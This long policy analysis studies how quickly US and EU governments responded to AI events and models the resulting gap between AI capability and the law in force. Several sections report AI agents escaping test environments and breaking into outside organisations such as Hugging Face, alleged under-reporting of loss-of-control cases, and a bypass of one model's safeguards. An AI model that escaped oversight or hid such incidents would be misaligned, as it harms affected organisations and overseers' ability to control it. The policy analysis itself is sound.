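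Both parties have taken an interest in regulating chatbots. In 2025 only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed companion chatbot laws. In the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed such or similar laws. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human and safeguards against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The parties disagree more about age checks and parental supervision, and Republican-supported bills are more likely to include strong versions of them.

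Data centres are another new area of restriction. For 15 years, state laws on them mostly granted tax breaks. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 28 data centre laws, many of which give states more control over construction and operation. Oklahoma, for example, requires electricity companies to set charges that recover the cost of serving very large customers. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

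IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found that state AI bills covering many sectors had become even rarer. States instead passed narrower laws, including at least six that restrict how health insurers use AI.

Legislatures have passed far fewer laws on frontier models than the public debate might suggest. After California and New York acted in 2025, Illinois was the only state close to passing a similar law by July 2026. It did pass one, with an added requirement for independent audits, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protections. Most recent AI laws concern chatbots, electricity costs, insurance or deepfakes, so a jump in a frontier model's capability could bring its developer few new duties even while AI legislation is booming.

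Competition with China is mainly a federal concern. The Commerce Department and its export control bureau have become more active on AI in recent years. A study of social media posts by members of Congress found that they had begun to describe AI as a contest with China well before the burst of 2023.

### Public pressure and the framing of AI

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether the American public influenced what members of Congress said about AI between 2017 and 2019. The study used about 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames, or ways of presenting the issue. The innovation frame concerns economic growth, the ethics frame covers harms such as bias and lost privacy, and the competition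 frame presents AI as a contest between countries. One post could contain several frames.

Over those three years, the ethics frame grew from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, and the competition frame grew from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, the ethics frame rose only from about 5–6% of posts to 8%, so its growth in Congress does not seem to have followed public interest.

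Schiff then estimated how congressional posting changed in weeks when the public posted more. The estimates come from a regression with ARIMA errors, which accounts for trends and for similarity between consecutive weeks. The table shows the change in congressional posts associated with a one standard deviation increase in public posts. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least that strong if none existed.

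| Frame | Usual congressional posts a week | Additional posts | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The association was much weaker in the other direction, with more congressional posts predicting only a 2.4% increase in public posts. Schiff also ran a vector autoregression, which lets the public, Congress and the newspaper influence one another over the following two weeks. The results were similar, and public posts accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI.

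Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The evidence that the public had influence on the first two is stronger than the evidence that its influence differed between topics. The estimates for innovation and ethics differ by about 7 percentage points, and Schiff's p-values imply a standard error of about 12 points for that difference if the two estimates are independent. The public may well have had a similar influence on both, with too few congressional posts to detect it for ethics.

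People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to be typical voters, and many of them probably work in technology. Schiff acknowledges that these users and members of Congress may have been reacting to the same events, such as a product launch. Even a strong effect on posts would not show that the public could get a bill passed.

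## How long governments took to respond to particular AI events

To measure how long a government took to respond to an AI event, we need the date of the event and the date of each of the four stages of response, from the first official action to the power to enforce. Yearly counts of bills and laws don't measure this. A binding decision on AI has come as soon as two months after a visible event, while the European Union's power to fine developers of general-purpose models came almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

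### The lags in one table

The table starts from four visible events:

- OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.
- On 22 October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company Character.AI, blaming its companion chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide.
- Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026.
- On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company.

The figures are months from the event, rounded to the nearest whole month. A dash means nothing had followed by early December 2026. "Existing" means the duty or power predated the event, and an asterisk marks a future date.

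| Event and response | First official action | Binding decision | Duties in force | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, November 2022** | | | | |
| Italian privacy order | 4 | 4 | existing | existing |
| US executive order | 3 | 11 | 14 | existing |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 5 | 18 | 32 | 44 |
| California, SB 53 | 9 | 34 | 37 | 37 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 27 | 37 | 49* | 49* |
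| Illinois, SB 315 | uncertain | 43–44 | 49* | 49* |
| **Chatbot lawsuit, October 2024** | | | | |
| New York companion law | uncertain | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| California companion law, SB 243 | 3 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| **Mythos, April 2026** | | | | |
| US export control directive | under 1 | 2 | 2 | existing |
| **OpenAI disclosure, July 2026** | | | | |
| Congress | 2 | – | – | – |
| California lawsuit | 1–2 | – | existing | existing |
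| European Commission inquiry | 2–3 | – | existing | under 1 |

These four events were chosen because they were prominent, and three of them had already led to a binding decision somewhere. The table therefore shows how long responses took when they came, but not how often events get no response. A fairer test would fix the list in advance, for example by including every model that beat the previous best score by a set margin, and follow each one for the same number of months.

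OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, at the start of the fastest progress on record. They set off no government response comparable to those that followed some other AI events. Seventeen days later, California's governor vetoed the most ambitious American bill on advanced AI.

The measured response time also depends on the starting date. Belgian newspapers had reported in March 2023 that a man killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Measured from that report, New York's AI companion law took 25 months instead of 7.

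The dashes should also be read with caution, because by early December only four and a half months had passed since the July disclosure. In the same amount of time after its release, ChatGPT had prompted hearings in Congress and the Italian order, but no government in the table had passed a new law in response.

### ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, such as in hiring or policing, and barely addressed models that people can use for almost anything. But it gave legislators a bill to amend, and in May 2023 committees of the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead. Negotiators settled the dispute on 9 December 2023, just over a year after ChatGPT's release.

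That political agreement was not legally binding. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024, and the member states gave final approval in May, 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers, gained its enforcement powers a year later (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, 56 months after ChatGPT's release.

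The EU thus spent 18 of the 44 months deciding, and the other 26 passed after the decision. Legislators wrote the EU's longest delay into the law because the AI Office was new and needed staff, and companies needed to know in detail what the rules required of them. Models of friction concentrate on the difficulty of reaching agreement, but legislators could shorten a delay of this kind without making agreement easier to reach.

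Counting from ChatGPT's release also makes the EU's procedure look faster than it is. The Commission's proposal took 37 months to win final approval and 63 to reach enforcement. If the Commission had first proposed the bill on the day ChatGPT was released, the same pace would have brought its enforcement powers in early 2028. A new bill might have moved faster under so much public attention, so this is only a rough estimate of the time the existing bill saved.

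The United States had no such bill. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings on AI in March 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October, 11 months after ChatGPT's release and about six weeks before the political agreement in Brussels. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it and before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began.

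Italy acted sooner than either. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority needed no vote because it was enforcing the EU's general privacy law. It was reacting to a leak ten days earlier of some users' conversation titles and payment details, so its real response time was shorter than the four months in the table. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes.

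### Frontier-model laws in the states

In September 2023, California State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline for regulating the most advanced AI models. He introduced it as a bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta, several venture capital firms and some of California's members of Congress opposed it. The legislature still passed it by large majorities in August.

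Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and did not account for where a system was used. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their report in June 2025.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it omits the shutdown requirement and the audits. The veto therefore delayed California's law by a year and weakened it. In terms of the threshold model, the pressure carried over to the next session but produced a smaller response.

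New York's RAISE Act took a little over nine months from introduction to signature, compared with almost 20 for California's two attempts. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. One likely reason New York moved faster is that SB 53 gave it a text that a governor had already accepted. The duties begin on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*), more than a year after Hochul signed the act.

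Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the independent audits that set it apart do not begin until 2028, 61 months after ChatGPT's release.

None of these laws was a response to a particular disaster. Measuring their lag from ChatGPT's release is a convention. Wiener's outline would be a fair starting point too, and using it would cut SB 53's lag from 34 months to 25. The opponents' campaign also moved to Washington. Brennen recounts that a group of Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate rejected it. That December, Trump ordered a federal task force to challenge state laws in court unless they were "minimally burdensome". Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

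### Companion chatbots

States responded much more quickly to companion chatbots. The Florida boy died in February 2024, and his mother's lawsuit made the case widely known that October. A California senator introduced SB 243 in January 2025. New York included rules on companion chatbots in its state budget, which Hochul signed in May 2025, less than seven months after the lawsuit. The rules took effect that November. Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

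A second case kept up the pressure while California was debating its bill. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son to suicide. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, soon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and was "encouraged" by the company's response. A phone call from an official can thus bring some change within weeks, but the company decides the details.

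According to Brennen, most of the similar laws that states passed in the first half of 2026 build on New York's and California's. Trump's December order listed child safety among the subjects that federal officials should leave to the states, which may have led state legislators to focus on chatbots rather than broader rules. Brennen adds that child safety would probably have drawn attention anyway.

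*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that by November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

### Federal control of model releases in 2026

Anthropic itself drew the US government's attention to Mythos by warning that the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Nine days after the announcement, a House subcommittee held a roundtable at which several members voiced concern about such disclosures. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Representative Maxwell Frost had no faith that Congress would put common-sense guardrails in place. Members elsewhere in the building were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security.

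The White House had already asked Congress in March for a federal framework that would override state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described its passage as unlikely, partly because the war, the budget and the approaching midterm elections left little time. Agenda-setting research describes this kind of competition for attention.

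The executive branch restricted two new Anthropic models within days of their release. In early June Trump had signed an order that set up a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials had not finished the framework when they first restricted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut both models down for everyone.

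The directive arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. This was the fastest response in the table from decision to effect. Anthropic disputed the decision in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that the government had seen only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this view, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, told reporters much the same after reading research on Fable by Amazon, an Anthropic backer. The government's side is hard to judge because it gave no details in its letter.

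Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved, in response to a request from the administration rather than an order. On the same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a selected group again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

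Two sources told CNBC that by mid-July the Trump administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat with her own AI bill, summed up the objection to governing this way: "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute. In August the White House described its voluntary framework to a few technology companies but did not publish it, so outsiders could not check whether it dealt with the risks that had prompted it. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that more than two dozen AI safety advocates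 asked for the framework's release and a nonprofit sued to obtain it.

### Congress after the July incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into outside organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Congress already had AI proposals to consider. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft in early June that would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group criticised it as too weak.

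The main effort came from the Senate, where Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill by 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. People close to the talks told Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. On this account, the break-ins had built up concern, and the resignation then led senators to negotiate. A backlog model would predict this pattern, though the sources may have cited the resignation because it was freshest in their minds.

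Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the negotiators considered requiring companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators' draft would also have let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state laws.

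Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their existing bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development, and some House Democrats wanted a select committee on AI if they won the chamber in November.

OpenAI itself was urging Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements, which removed one usual obstacle. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that agreement was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The talks had stalled less than three weeks after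 they were first reported. In November, Londono (2026) expected the next Congress to be keener on regulation but pointed out that any law would have to survive a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute).

### States and the European Commission after July

State officials could act under existing laws. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They demanded that the company preserve its records and stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show that such testing was safe. The letter was not binding, but in it they warned that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws that they enforce.

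Bonta, a Democrat, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the disclosure. California had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases, but had told the public of only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

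California's lawsuit relies on the state's law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, a doctrine for activities that endanger a whole community. Both are far older than modern AI. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties alone would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the orders matter more. The court had not ruled by early December, so the entry for the binding decision is still blank.

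California also enacted two AI safety laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, within two months of the incidents. According to LaCasse, the first has the state designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the second creates a registry of AI auditors. Both bills dated from early 2025, so the incidents at most helped them pass. The assessments are not due until 2028, and the registry not until 2029.

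By chance, the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. If the same thing had happened in July 2025, not even the duties would have been in force. The office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the office sent the requests because it found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient.

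In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

However, the AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during internal tests, not from a product on sale. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not apply, the EU had duties and powers in place almost on the day of the incidents but no rule that covered them.

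### What separates fast responses from slow ones

Executives and regulators took 2, 4 and 11 months after an event to reach binding decisions, while legislatures took 7 to 44. The executives and regulators didn't need a vote, but in all three cases they also used powers from an earlier law, and it is hard to tell from so few cases how much each advantage helped. California's lawsuit suggests that existing law helps even where the executive cannot decide alone, because Bonta could file within four months, though a court must still rule.

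Governments act faster when a bill is already under way, as in Brussels, or when they have a text to copy, as in New York, but neither is enough to get a law passed. Congress had at least two drafts when the July incidents happened and a third by September, and it passed none of them. New York's companion law was part of the state budget, which has to pass every year. A proposal attached to such a bill does not need its own place on the agenda.

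The most obvious difference between companion chatbots and frontier models is that the chatbots had identifiable victims. Legislators could hear from parents whose children had died, whereas SB 1047 and SB 53 concerned catastrophes that had not happened. The July incidents did have a victim, but it was a company, Hugging Face, which said the intruders had reached only five customer datasets.

Newsom's decisions on chatbots suggest that a bill's outcome depends on more than whether people have been harmed. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill responding to the same deaths. AB 1064 would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. It would have cost companies far more than SB 243, and technology firms fought it harder. SB 1047 and SB 53, which had the same author, differ in a similar way. In both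 pairs, Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and signed the milder one, which suggests that organised opposition strongly influences the content of legislation. That influence is hard to prove because Newsom also gave reasons of principle for both vetoes.

A large company's support did not produce a federal law in 2026. Trump opposed legislation, although his administration had taken two models off the market in June without a new law. A president who can already act alone may see a law as more of a limit than a help.

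The quickest decisions also lasted the least time. Italy's order kept ChatGPT offline for about four weeks, the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The first two ended because the companies met the governments' conditions, so their short duration doesn't mean they failed. Biden's order ended because a new president disagreed with it. Statutes are harder to repeal, but legislators can weaken them before anyone has to comply, as Colorado did with its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination.

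## Calculating the gap between capability and the law in force

When policy responds late, how far the law falls behind AI depends on how fast AI improves and on where the delay occurs. A small calculation based on Jones and Baumgartner's threshold model illustrates this, but its threshold and units are invented, so it is not a forecast.

### The threshold model with a rising signal

Signals in the simulation by Jones and Baumgartner average zero, so after twelve periods their sum is as likely to be negative as positive. If they averaged 0.5 instead, to represent AI's upward trend, with the same standard deviation of 1, the chance of a negative sum would fall to about 4%. Most of the backlog would then remain until the government dealt with it.

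Elsewhere in their article, Jones and Baumgartner consider an upward trend in policy rather than in the signal. They report that the typical American federal programme has grown by about 4% a year since 1947, partly because the economy grew too. At that rate, a programme takes almost 18 years to double.

The simplest case of rising capability has no randomness. Capability rises by 0.5 units a month, and the government receives a signal of the same size. The government does nothing until the pressure exceeds a threshold of 3. After six months the backlog is exactly 3, which does not exceed the threshold. In month 7 the pressure reaches 3.5, the government responds to all of it, and the cycle starts again. The backlog at the end of each month is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and then 0, an average of 1.5.

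Suppose that each response takes effect 12 months later. Capability rises by 6 units in that time, so the law in force is on average 7.5 units behind instead of 1.5. If capability rises twice as fast, the government reaches its threshold sooner, but the 12-month delay adds 12 units to the gap instead of 6.

| | Capability rises 0.5 a month | Capability rises 1 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Month of the first response | 7 | 4 |
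| Size of the response | 3.5 | 4 |
| Average backlog | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rise during the 12-month delay | 6 | 12 |
| Average gap between capability and the law in force | 7.5 | 13.5 |

The general formula is

average gap = C/2 + rD

where C is the threshold, r is the monthly rise in capability, and D is the number of months between a decision and its application. It is exact when C is a multiple of r and a close approximation otherwise. The pace of progress multiplies the delay but not the threshold. Halving the threshold would therefore narrow the gap by 1 unit or less at either pace, while halving the delay would narrow it by 3 units at the slower pace and 6 at the faster one.

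Other versions of the model give similar results. If the government responds to 40% of each signal below the threshold, the burst comes in month 10 and the backlog averages 1.35. Under the rule as Jones and Baumgartner print it, a response matches only the current signal, so the backlog would stay at 3 and the government would respond a little every month from then on instead of in a burst. Even then, a faster pace wouldn't increase the threshold's share of the gap.

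The result depends on the threshold staying fixed. Robertson (2023) argues in *Timing the Regulatory Tightrope* that waiting lets regulators learn about a new financial product but also gives the product time to gain supporters, who can be very hard to overcome. If the threshold started at 3 and rose by 0.25 a month while the government waited, the first response would come in month 13 instead of month 7.

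### Converting lags into growth

Real response lags can replace the invented units. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a lag is

growth = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The table applies this to three lags. The lag from the Florida chatbot lawsuit to duties under New York's companion law is 12 months. From ChatGPT's release, the lag is 32 months to the EU's duties for general-purpose models and 44 months to its powers to enforce them. A doubling time of seven months is close to the long-run trend in METR's time horizon, and 129 days is the doubling time METR fitted to the period after 2023.

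| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 7.1 times | 8 times |
| 32 months | 24 times | 187 times | 256 times |
| 44 months | 78 times | about 1,330 times | 2,048 times |

Small errors in the doubling time become large errors in estimated growth over a long lag. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 104 to 158 days, which gives a 44-month growth figure between about 360 and 7,500. Even a 10% error, slightly more than ErnestScribbler found in any variation of METR's analysis, would change the figure to about 690 or 2,970. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but that would not affect the growth figures if every model's horizon rose by the same percentage.

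The table also uses a constant growth rate, but progress sped up after ChatGPT's release. If the doubling time was 210 days until the end of 2023 and 129 days afterwards, the horizon would have grown about 83-fold by the start of the EU's duties and about 590-fold by the start of enforcement.

Some of that growth was easier to achieve than the multiples suggest. Extrapolating back from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes puts the best models at 2 minutes around early 2023 and 30 minutes around late 2024. Fithian found that tasks in this range are almost equally hard for AI, so that fifteenfold increase required only a modest improvement in ability.

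Further acceleration would have the opposite effect. Doubling the pace would square every figure in the table, so growth over a 12-month lag would rise from 7-fold to about 51-fold. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled, but that estimate uses a different index and covers only one company, so it doesn't justify halving the 129-day doubling time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a case in which progress keeps accelerating because more capable AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. Its capability index ends at 1, where AI surpasses human scientific ability in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and for the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom. AI takes about 15 months to move through the first half of the index and about 3 months to move through the second.

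By the same equations, the first three months cover only about 4% of the index, so a three-month delay would widen the gap about twelve times as much at the end as at the beginning. These numbers come from an assumed scenario, not measurements. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a similar one, in which computing power grows eightfold during an 18-month takeoff. If progress did follow such a path, a government that relied on past experience would find that its usual delay left the law much further behind than before.

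### Published models of regulatory lag

Models of regulatory delay differ on whether saving a month is worth the same at every stage. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) compares starting a law earlier with rolling it out faster. It represents the technology and the law's coverage as S-shaped curves from 0 to 1, and measures the total burden as the area between the curves where the technology is ahead. The law's curve uses the dates of the EU AI Act, which entered into force 1.67 years after ChatGPT's release and generally applied two years later.

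Starting a year earlier cut the burden by 64.2%, while shortening the rollout by a year cut it by 30.3%. The difference comes from how Kim models coverage, which rises from 10% at the start of the rollout to 90% at the end. Both changes bring the 90% point forward by a year, but an earlier start moves the halfway point forward by a year, while a faster rollout moves it forward by six months.

If the law had no effect until the end of its rollout, the two changes would each cut the burden by about 38%. The comparison therefore depends on how much a law achieves before it fully applies. Companies may change their behaviour before their duties apply, which favours an earlier start. A regulator without enforcement powers may achieve little, which narrows the difference between the two options. Kim describes the percentages as illustrative, not precise predictions.

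Kim's technology curve also levels off. It is almost at its maximum four years after ChatGPT's release, so the law eventually catches up no matter how slowly it moves. In the rising-signal calculation, capability keeps growing and the law never catches up.

The harm from delay may not increase smoothly either. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates 240 agents and an institution that responds to their behaviour using out-of-date information. When the agents reacted to the institution but did not learn, 90% of runs were stable at a delay of two steps, but the system tipped sharply into runaway behaviour between two and three. The system tolerated longer delays when the institution responded more gradually. This shows how a small extra delay could do much more harm than an earlier one of the same length. However, the steps do not correspond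 to months, and AI capability may not react to regulation as the simulated agents do, so the study cannot be used to calculate a critical delay for AI law.

Another option is to slow the technology. In the formula for the average gap, halving the pace reduces the delay's contribution as much as halving the delay does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator that caps how far a firm can scale up a technology in each period and revises the cap as it learns. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from harm than society does.

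Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result. The proof relies partly on scaling up being irreversible. A firm that stays below the cap can still stop if bad news arrives, and society also benefits from that caution. They add that slower scaling gives more time for laws and safety research. However, the regulator in their model can revise the cap every period and apply it immediately, which a government with a lag of several years may be unable to do.

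Governments can also have good reasons to wait. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, look for the best date for a law to take effect when the chance of a crisis rises over time. A law that takes effect too early costs money that might never have been needed, and lawmakers give up the chance to learn more before deciding. If it comes too late, the crisis may arrive before it. In their simplest case, the best date is when

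p = iK / (V − K)

Here p is the yearly chance of a crisis if none has happened yet, i is the yearly rate at which lawmakers discount the future, K is the cost of making the law, and V is the value the law would preserve. If K is 10, V is 110 and i is 5%, the law should take effect once p reaches 0.5%.

That is the date for the law to take effect, so a legislature that needs 32 months would have to begin 32 months earlier, when the risk might still look too small to justify the cost. Fagan and Khan also find that the best date is earlier when people's own precautions make a law more effective, because people prepare less for a law that is a long way off.

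Regulatory delay can also hold the technology back. Prieger, in *The Timing of Product Innovation and Regulatory Delay*, finds that when the cost of innovation falls over time, an extra day of regulatory delay postpones a new product by more than a day. Where AI companies need permission before releasing a model, a slow government could therefore delay the release rather than leave the model unregulated.

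### When stronger models do not outgrow the law

All these calculations can overstate the problem, because a model's measured ability does not show how much risk it poses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap between AI capability and people's capacity to control it, but warns that the direction in which the gap is changing does not determine whether control is adequate. A growing gap may stay within a safe margin for some time, and a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start. A better model also does not automatically gain wider permissions or more influence in the real world.

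Progress on benchmarks may also be faster than progress at work, as Naam argues. If abilities at work were a constant fraction of abilities on benchmarks, the growth figures would not change. But if abilities at work doubled half as fast, every 258 days, they would grow about 37-fold over 44 months instead of 1,330-fold.

The law in force includes much more than AI laws. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* examined 684 federal documents on AI, but its database typically excludes general laws that also apply to AI. The study therefore cautions that low coverage of a sector in these documents does not show that the sector is inadequately governed. General laws, such as a ban on fraud, can still apply to a more capable model.

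Broad wording does not always keep a law up to date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the drafters of the 1976 US Copyright Act tried to write it in technology-neutral terms, yet home video recorders and digital streaming later led to disputes they had not foreseen. A broad standard leaves courts or regulators to work out the details case by case, so some of the delay comes after the law passes rather than before. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, a court has yet to settle what the older laws require of the company.

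A government can also make up for a delay by going further than current pressure requires. Suppose that, in the slower worked case, every response exceeds the pressure by 6 units, enough to cover the next 12 months of growth. The average gap then falls from 7.5 to 4.5. But the largest gap is still 9, because the government in this model waits 19 months instead of 7 before it responds again. Lawmakers would also need a good idea of what AI will be able to do in a year, and stricter rules than necessary have drawbacks.

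### AI tools in lawmaking

AI may also make governments faster. Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, testified to a House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980. The UK Cabinet Office estimates that 25 analysts need three months to process a consultation with 30,000 responses. Noveck says AI tools can summarise thousands of comments in minutes and remove duplicates.

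Some legislatures already use AI on bills as well as comments. Brazil's Ulysses system helps staff analyse bills and flags conflicting amendments, while Chile's CAMINAR system checks proposals against the constitution. Brazil's Senate has also begun using AI to sort the questions citizens submit for hearings. Citizens sent 69,000 questions for 440 hearings in 2024, up from 46,000 for 546 hearings the year before, and senators responded to roughly 90% of them. These examples suggest that a legislature can handle more information, but Noveck gives no example of a law that passed sooner because of AI.

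The possible time savings look modest next to the EU's 44-month lag. Removing three months of analysis would shorten the lag to 41 months and, at a 129-day doubling time, reduce capability growth over that period from about 1,330-fold to about 820-fold. Even if AI tools halved the 18 months between ChatGPT's release and the binding decision, the lag would still be 35 months and the growth about 310-fold. AI might help officials write guidance during the 26 months after the decision, but the law would apply sooner only if legislators chose earlier dates.

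Procedure can also cancel out the benefit of faster analysis. Madrid's online platform attracted more than 28,000 proposals from residents in seven years, but only one became policy. Each proposal needed support from 1% of the population and then had to wait more than a year for a final decision. Software that sorted the proposals instantly would have left both requirements in place. Faster drafting also does not by itself make opponents more willing to compromise.

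*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) offers a way to estimate how long a gain in productivity would last. It concerns people who supervise AI output, not legislators, but the arithmetic is similar. If the workload and the capacity to handle it both grow at compound rates, the workload overtakes capacity after

t = ln(s) / (ln(1+g) − ln(1+h))

years, where s is the ratio of capacity to workload at the start, g is the workload's yearly growth rate and h is the growth rate of capacity.

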